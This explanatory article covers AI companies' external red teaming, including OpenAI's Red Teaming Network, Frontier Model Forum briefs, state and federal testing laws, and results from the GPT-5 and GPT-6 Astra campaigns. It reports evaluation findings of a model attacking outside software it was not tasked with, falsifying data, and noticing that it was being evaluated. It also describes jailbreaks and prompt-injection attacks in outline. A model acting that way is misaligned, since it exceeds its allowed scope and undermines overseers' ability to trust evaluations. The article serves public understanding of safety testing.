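# External red teaming by AI companies: the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, the Frontier Model Forum and the question of independence

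## Why did AI companies turn to outside red teamers, and what do governments now require?

Red teaming is structured, adversarial probing of an AI model or product to find harmful capabilities, outputs or weaknesses. Testers act as attackers, for example by trying to get a chatbot to give weapon-making instructions or to trick a software agent into doing something its owner never authorised. In external red teaming, the company invites people from outside its staff to take part, usually before release. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have set up permanent arrangements for this work. The best known are the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts OpenAI can call on for testing, and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the companies fund and that publishes guidance on testing.

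Military planners used "red team" for the side that played the enemy in an exercise, and computer security firms adopted the term for specialists who break into a client's network with permission. AI developers borrowed it from security and broadened its meaning. In a footnote to its 2023 call for testers, OpenAI acknowledged that people now use the term for open-ended exploration of what a model can do, stress tests of safeguards, automated attacks by other language models, and expert feedback on how serious a weakness is. It said it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances". A reader who knows red teaming from banking or defence may imagine hired specialists free to break into a system, when the company means, for example, a chemist who spent a few hours questioning a chatbot.

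Testing also differs by who does it. First-party testing is done by the company's own staff, second-party testing by outsiders the company invites or hires, and third-party testing by outsiders the company neither selects nor directs, such as a university group that probes a public chatbot on its own initiative. Longpre (2025), a doctoral student at MIT, classed both OpenAI's network and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as second parties in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. He credited in-house teams with expertise and the deepest access, but argued that their coverage is limited because about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages that no internal team can speak fluently. Third-party testers bring the widest range of people and the most independence, and he wants all three kinds of testing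 side by side.

OpenAI's network is second-party testing because OpenAI controls who takes part. It admits the members, chooses which of them to call for each campaign (one exercise on a particular model, product or risk), pays them, and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI presented the network as a complement to outside governance "such as third party audits". In company documents and statutes, "third party" often means any outsider, even one the company has chosen and put under contract.

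### The pledges of 2023

OpenAI used outside testers before it publicly pledged to. It brought in external experts to probe DALL·E 2, its image generator, in 2022, and to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The first joint promise came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

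In the first of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They would develop a testing regime for all major public releases within scope, "including drawing on independent domain experts", and would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and bias. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing in a report on each significant new model.

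Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies made no promises about who would choose the independent experts, how much time and access they would get, or whether they could publish their findings. An Associated Press report that day, which PBS News carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

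The second commitment was to "establish or join a forum" for shared safety standards, and on 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI opened applications to its Red Teaming Network on 19 September. On 24 October the Forum published its first brief, about what red teaming means.

Six days later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often carried out in a controlled setting and in cooperation with developers. Dedicated "red teams" most often do the testing. The definition covers in-house teams as well as outside ones.

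The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models send the government their red-team results. Initially, this covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to affect real or virtual events, so a company that had run no such test had no results to report. The order did not require anyone to hire outside testers or publish the reports.

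OpenAI first invited outside testers more than a year before it signed any public pledge, so such pledges cannot be why it started. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that White House officials conceded that some of the companies already did some of what they were promising. According to the same report, what was new was that all of them committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

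Policy pressure does more to explain the formal structures. The connection is closest for the Forum, which matches the wording of the second commitment and appeared within a week of it. Four competitors could hardly have designed a joint organisation in five days, so they had probably prepared the pledge and the Forum together. The evidence is weaker for the network. OpenAI said it wanted a standing group of experts in place of "one-off engagements and selection processes" before each major launch, and did not mention the White House. It may have been responding to the July pledge, but the timing fits equally well if it was outgrowing an informal arrangement.

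### From pledges to law

The American reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The 2023 commitments were separate from that order. Their signatories had said they intended to keep them in effect until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but the commitments set no penalty for stopping.

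Europe went further on testing the models themselves. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which they can do in-house. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, goes beyond the Act by requiring companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5). The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, a judgement that rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

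Signing the Code is optional, and companies may show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls began a year later. The Code makes outside testing the default for signatories, who find and appoint the evaluators themselves. The second exemption matters because few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), and the companies already employ many of the people who could.

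Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, all of which put their heavier duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. California came first with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires such a developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among nine other matters, how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". The developer must also disclose with each new model "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Because these are duties of disclosure, on a plain reading a company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, and a company that does use them can choose whichever it likes.

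Under SB 53, a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise of outside testing in that framework becomes a legal obligation. This also gives cautious developers a reason to keep the promise vague. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

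New York's law takes the same approach. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the two clauses on third parties are the same as California's, and the company still decides whether to bring in outsiders and which ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

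Legislators in both states had considered requiring outside audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, which the law firm ZwillGen counts among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 did include annual audits, but only from 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted section does not require them. New York's bill originally required large developers to retain outside auditors to verify compliance, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

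### Illinois and the audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models, though the statute requires less than that suggests. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must each year "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor checks whether the company did what the section and its own framework require, and assesses its internal controls. The section does not require the auditor to attack the model. Because the clause on third-party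 testing is copied from California, a company could in principle pass its audit even if no outsider had ever red-teamed its models, as long as its public statements about this were accurate.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and must see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe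 and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

These terms protect the auditor's judgement better than an ordinary consulting contract. But in the classification Longpre uses, the arrangement is still second-party because the company selects the outsider and sets many of the conditions.

Other legislators are considering ways to reduce developers' control over their auditors. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois requirement as the only one of its kind in the United States. It also pointed to a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Developers would still hire their own auditors, but only from a government-approved pool. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. According to Morrison Foerster, a developer can satisfy the Illinois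 act by following a federal regime only if that regime includes independent audits.

### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has also taken up testing AI models itself. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". A May draft set the period at 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

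Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or pre-release approval. Federal agencies do the assessing, so a participating company cannot choose its tester as it could under the European Code or the Illinois act. The public gains little direct evidence from the process, because the benchmarks are classified and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order also concerns cyber capabilities, a much narrower field than the biological, societal and other risks in the 2023 pledge.

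How voluntary the system is in practice is disputed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is in effect a licensing system. If that is right, the government's testers have gained leverage over releases that no outside red teamer has had. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the testers use it, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in early November.

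## How does a company run external red teaming, and what does it find?

OpenAI ran its first external campaigns as one-off exercises for particular launches. In early 2022 outside experts tested the image generator DALL·E 2, mostly by hand, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). For GPT-4 the company gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3 it looked for people who understood misleading images and biased portrayals.

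The Red Teaming Network, launched in September 2023, gave OpenAI a list of people to call on. OpenAI told applicants they might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. The open call named 26 fields, from anthropology and child safety to steganography (hiding messages inside other content). Applicants did not need experience with AI, but OpenAI wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. It also favoured people who spoke more than one language. Members could publish their other research, but their red teaming could stay confidential indefinitely. Between campaigns, they could compare methods and findings with one another.

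OpenAI gave no membership figure in the announcement. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. The company said only that it would consider opening another round, and the page has no notice of one. It is hard to judge how much of OpenAI's later testing the network accounts for, because the company reports totals for "external testers" without separating network members from contractors and specialist firms.

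### The steps of a campaign

The fullest account of the method comes from OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes a process that starts with threat modelling, or working out who might use the model to harm whom, and how. The company's internal teams set the first priorities because they have seen early test results and have an idea of where the model has improved. They also consider past policy problems and the product's likely uses. For the natural sciences, for example, they might ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper or possible for people with less expertise.

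These questions determine whom the company invites. It may consider profession, education, age, gender, location and languages, and it can turn to individual experts, academic groups or specialist red-teaming firms. Testers can then broaden or refine the questions. But the company's expectations shape the campaign from the start, and a risk that nobody inside has thought of will come up only if the company happens to invite someone who thinks of it.

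Next, the company decides which version of the model to provide and through which interface. An API lets testers run many prompts by script, while the consumer product shows them what ordinary users will see. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side and ask set questions about them. The company gives testers written instructions that describe the model, its known limitations and sometimes its safeguards. When the aim is to discover new risks, OpenAI often lets testers explore freely. In more structured campaigns, it assigns them particular threats and a fixed format for reporting results.

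Testers then write up their findings, usually in a set format that covers the prompts and the model's replies, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for it. After the campaign, OpenAI staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe. When they do, the company's view prevails because the company writes the policies.

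### Four levels of access

The version testers receive limits what they can find. The white paper describes four kinds of access as examples, not a complete list.

| What testers receive | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What the model can do before safety work begins | How safe the released product will be; also some capabilities, because an unfinished model is harder to use and less helpful |
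| A pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests, and what later training has added to its abilities | The effect of protections that the company has yet to add |
| A pre-release model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system | How well several layers of protection work together | The effect of account monitoring, policy enforcement and responses to abuse, which may not be running yet |
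| The released product | How the full set of protections performs in use | The chance to fix a problem before the public meets it |

A tester with the first kind of access might obtain dangerous instructions that the finished product would block, which would show the company how much depends on its safeguards. A tester with the third kind might fail to obtain the same instructions and learn little about what the model knows. A statement that outsiders tested a model before release therefore means little unless the company also says which version they tested.

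Ahmad and colleagues consider these four levels of access effective for the risks of deployment. They say deeper access can help with other work, such as studying a model's internal workings or drawing out its full abilities.

### What happens to the findings

Some campaigns have led OpenAI to change its products. While testing the speech feature of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, red teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. This created a risk of impersonation and fraud, and it was also a product fault because the assistant should keep to its preset voices. OpenAI used the data to build protections and a test that detects when the output departs from the approved voice. In the DALL·E work, testers found a type of indirect wording that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before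 deployment.

The company gets more lasting value from such findings by turning them into automated tests, which it can run cheaply on every later model. For DALL·E 3, red teamers found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI started with their prompts and had GPT-4 generate many more like them. ChatGPT's language model normally rewrites a user's request before passing it to DALL·E 3, so an automated classifier checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it into an acceptable one.

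A finding about GPT-4 led less directly to new tests. Testers noticed that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI then built an experiment to study whether a model could compress or encrypt a message that another model could recover.

In these cases, outsiders found faults the company had missed, early enough for it to act. It is unclear how often this happens, because OpenAI chose the examples and the white paper doesn't count the findings that led to no change. The white paper does describe other limits. A campaign tests a model at one moment, while the company may keep updating the product for months. The work is expensive, and repeated contact with disturbing material can harm the people who do it. Early access gives testers with research or business interests a head start. A written record of a new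 jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards) could help attackers if it leaked. As models grow more capable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds", which a company cannot set for itself, and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

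### The GPT-5 campaigns

The external testing of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best example of a large programme with published numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 external testers and experts put in more than 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each. Some specialists may have worked for weeks and others for an afternoon, but the average is close to what OpenAI had asked of network members. Twelve hours is a short time in which to learn an unfamiliar system and plan a sustained attack on it.

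OpenAI ran several campaigns on an internal research platform, through the programming interface for software developers, and in ChatGPT. The work focused on violent attack planning, jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. OpenAI describes the campaigns as assessments of gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, while a faster model answers most questions in ChatGPT.

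For the attack-planning campaign, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Each typed requests of their choosing into an interface that showed two anonymous answers, one from gpt-5-thinking and one from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. They rated which answer was safer throughout each conversation and wrote a detailed assessment at the end. After adjusting for differences between conversations and users, OpenAI found that the testers judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.7% to 66.5%.

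That interval is narrow for a panel of 25. If every rating were independent, an interval that narrow would require about 4,500 ratings, or roughly 180 per person. Ratings by one person in one conversation are not independent, and OpenAI does not explain its adjustment in detail. The testers' preference is clear, but another 25 experts could well produce a figure outside the interval.

OpenAI also calls the effect "large" and gives its size as 0.61. The measure is Cohen's h, which expresses the distance between two proportions:

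h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Calculating h from 65.1% and 34.9%, the shares of comparisons that GPT-5 and o3 won, gives 0.61. But o3 lost every comparison that GPT-5 won, so the second share is just 100% minus the first, and using both counts the same advantage twice. The natural baseline is 50%, because each model would have won half the time if the testers had seen no difference in safety. Against that baseline, h is about 0.31. Statisticians usually treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, so even OpenAI's figure falls short of "large", and the corrected one is closer to small than to medium.

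A bigger problem is that a relative rating cannot show that a model is safe. If both models gave an attacker useful help and GPT-5 gave slightly less of it, GPT-5 would win the comparison. OpenAI attributes the result largely to how much detail the answers contained and to a training method that teaches the model to give safe partial answers instead of refusing. The testers also judged how well jailbreaks worked and how useful the information would be for an attack, but for this campaign OpenAI published only the win rates. GPT-5 probably improved on o3, but the win rates don't show how often it gave dangerous help.

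In the prompt-injection campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were classed as notable. OpenAI does not explain who chose those 10 or by what standard, and the other 37 may have been duplicates, minor faults or matters of dispute. The company changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on other risks, which suggests that it launched the product with some known weaknesses unfixed. The public still learns more from a count of concrete faults than from a preference between two models, because the company can fix each fault and test again.

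Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that also sells its models, tested gpt-5-thinking separately. More than 70 of its security and safety experts tested successive versions over several weeks, and they used automated tools to extend the testing to nearly a million adversarial conversations in 18 areas of harm. Microsoft concluded that the model was at least as safe as o3 in most critical areas. It saw room for improvement in how the model responded to some people in mental or emotional distress, a weakness that OpenAI had also found in earlier models. Microsoft has the skills and scale for such work, but it is a poor substitute for a disinterested tester because it has a commercial interest in the product.

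### Red teaming and other outside assessments

By late 2025 OpenAI had begun to use the term "red teaming" more narrowly. In the 2024 white paper, the term covered the search for new risks, attacks on safeguards, expert advice and independent assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) used it for detailed stress tests of safeguards that also provide data for future tests. The company listed three other kinds of work under third-party assessment.

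In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to assess a particular capability. For example, METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests practical knowledge of virology. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some evaluators early versions with fewer safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

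In a methodology review, the company runs the experiments and outsiders check how it ran and interpreted them. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It retrained the models itself to see how dangerous an attacker could make them by retraining them. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could afford to repeat that work. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined the method and some of the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Its red-teaming campaigns have generally lacked such a record.

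In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a structured survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a version trained to answer even harmful requests. They then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

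The separation is useful because attacking a safeguard, measuring a capability and reviewing a method have different purposes. But it also makes comparisons over time harder. The white paper counted scientists' assessment of how the o1 models handled biological protocols as red teaming, while similar work could count as expert probing under the 2025 scheme. A drop in the number of "red teamers" between system cards could therefore reflect a change of label.

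OpenAI still controls the work under the new categories. Third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers them all payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's safety framework. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so the quality of its safeguards matters more than it did for GPT-5.

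Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They had grey-box access, meaning that, unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that met the required standard, which was to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI does not name the organisations in its account of this work, or say how many people took part or for how long, so the result is harder to weigh than the GPT-5 figures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary for general readers, refers only in passing to "internal and external jailbreak testing".

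OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. They had an advantage over the outside firms because they could see the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI does not say whether these jailbreaks would have met the outside firms' standard, but the four firms' clean result does not mean there were no jailbreaks to find.

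Much of the internal search was automated. One measured part used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing used by the models that generated the attacks. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 such hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Automated attackers can now try far more attacks than human testers with a few hours each, so people can concentrate on unfamiliar risks and on judging how serious a result is.

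Other organisations, which OpenAI does name, supplied more informative numbers. SecureBio found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Unlike the GPT-5 comparison with o3, these results include absolute rates as well as relative ones. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused, though the answers may have varied in how dangerous they were.

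Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tested Astra with prompt injections drawn from a set of 1,810. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which means 0.21% succeeded. The two results are closer than they look, because if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.6% per attempt would give an attacker about an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

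The least favourable result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. No real system was at risk. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. A search for jailbreaks would not have shown what the model does unprompted.

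Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Apollo's samples included text showing awareness of being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

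## What has the Frontier Model Forum published and paid for?

OpenAI changed its terms for outside testing between 2024 and 2025, and its rivals can set their own. One of the Frontier Model Forum's tasks is to give the companies a shared vocabulary and methods. In May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members in congressional testimony, which the Forum published.

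The Forum is a non-profit but not a charity. Its *Our mission* gives its legal form as 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, and states that members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The board that oversees Meserole has six members, one from each company, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. OpenAI's representative, for instance, is its head of national security policy.

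The Frontier Model Forum's founders also promised an Advisory Board with "a range of perspectives and expertise" in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (October 2023). The annual report published two years later doesn't list one. The Forum says it does not lobby, though it answers federal requests for comment.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, even if newer models outperform it. The Forum's *Membership* also requires the company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

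The company must give evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. It does not have to let outsiders test any particular model, and it could probably meet the condition by backing a handful of studies. Members have gone further on written policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all six had published a frontier AI framework by February 2026. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards.

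### What counts as red teaming

The Forum published its first brief, *What is Red Teaming?*, in October 2023. It defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This covers flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in a model's output. The definition doesn't specify who does the probing, and this varies widely across the brief's four case studies, one from each founding company.

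Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and assembled more than 20 experts from across the company, in fields such as law, engineering and security, to explore the raw model. The group also gave a few national-security specialists access to the model and interviewed them. Later, more than 50 of the company's experts tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, with its safeguards in place. They worked in weekly rounds, each covering particular features and risks. They started from the list of risks found in the raw model but still discovered new ones. Microsoft concluded that a company needs to test both the underlying model and the finished product.

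Google DeepMind used a language model, rather than people, to write questions for another model, called Gopher. An automated classifier then picked out the questions that drew harmful replies. The first model wrote about 500,000 questions, which were at least as good at drawing offensive replies as questions people had written for earlier research.

In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming its models with leading biosecurity experts. They began by identifying the most important threats, the obstacles attackers face, and tasks that would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring used on its public products. They found that the models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic worried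 that, without safeguards, models could help people misuse biology within two to three years. It described red teaming as "more art than science" and used the findings to build repeatable tests.

In the remaining case, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Outside specialists were central to the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Microsoft relied mainly on its own staff and DeepMind on software. The Forum presented all four as red teaming, but it set no minimum for the number of testers, their hours or their access, and did not require members to publish their findings. The brief is a useful record of early practice, but a company that promises red teaming in this sense commits itself to very little.

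The Frontier Model Forum has not devoted another publication to red teaming. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, and only the first brief has red teaming in its title. But two briefs from December 2024 narrowed the term by treating red teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks and controlled trials. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who have access to the model with people who do not. They might ask both groups to carry out steps in making a pathogen, one with the model and the other with only a web search. Red teaming is more adversarial, because the testers often imitate a particular kind of attacker.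 The Forum considers it good for discovering risks and deciding which matter most, after which more systematic tests can measure how common those risks are.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* described red-team exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". It said that people generally carry them out and that automated versions were still under development, so DeepMind's automated Gopher experiment does not fit the description well. An appendix lists 18 public sources on biological evaluations. Twelve involved benchmarks and six involved red teaming, including some that involved both.

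The narrower usage makes company reports easier to interpret, since a fixed set of automatically marked questions no longer counts as red teaming. But neither brief limits the term to work by outsiders, so a company can still use it for a purely internal exercise.

### Outside checks on safety claims

In *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report from August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions that an outside assessment can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

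Confirmation means checking the company's own work. Suppose a developer reports that, in its tests, a model fell just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. An assessor could rerun the tests to see whether the result holds. The assessor could instead review the method, for instance by checking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. In a broader review, the assessor examines the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

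For robustness, assessors test the model with their own methods. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for measuring autonomous research ability and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, or covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. This category also includes adversarial testing, the closest match to red teaming. According to the Forum, such tests reveal that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful capabilities accessible.

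Supplementation adds skills or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design a test for a risk that the company's AI researchers would not recognise. The specialist then helps build the company's assessment rather than checking its conclusions, though the company may count the work as a third-party assessment.

The categories that OpenAI published three months later fit this scheme closely. Its methodology reviews are a form of confirmation, its independent evaluations serve robustness, and its expert probing is mostly supplementation. Two companies may still use different labels, but readers can use these purposes to compare what outsiders actually did for each.

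The Forum says its report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and that no such standards yet exist. Under the report, developers may engage assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths the developers expect to be most useful. Assessors should exercise independent judgement, but receive only the information they need and keep to confidentiality agreements. The report leaves accreditation, sustainable funding and protocols for sharing findings to future work.

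In one passage, the Forum uses the term "third party" more broadly than OpenAI does. It says that open-ended assessment can also involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. A separate internal team can catch mistakes, but a reader who sees its work described as a third-party assessment would reasonably assume that someone outside the company did it.

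### Rating jailbreaks

In March 2025, members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing this information is more useful if the companies agree on how serious a given jailbreak is.

In November 2026 the Forum released a method for deciding this in one field, the misuse of models for cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* names four categories:

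- Capability gain: what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.
- Capability scope: how wide a range of abilities it unlocks.
- Ease of deployment: how readily an attacker can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery: how readily an attacker can find or obtain it.

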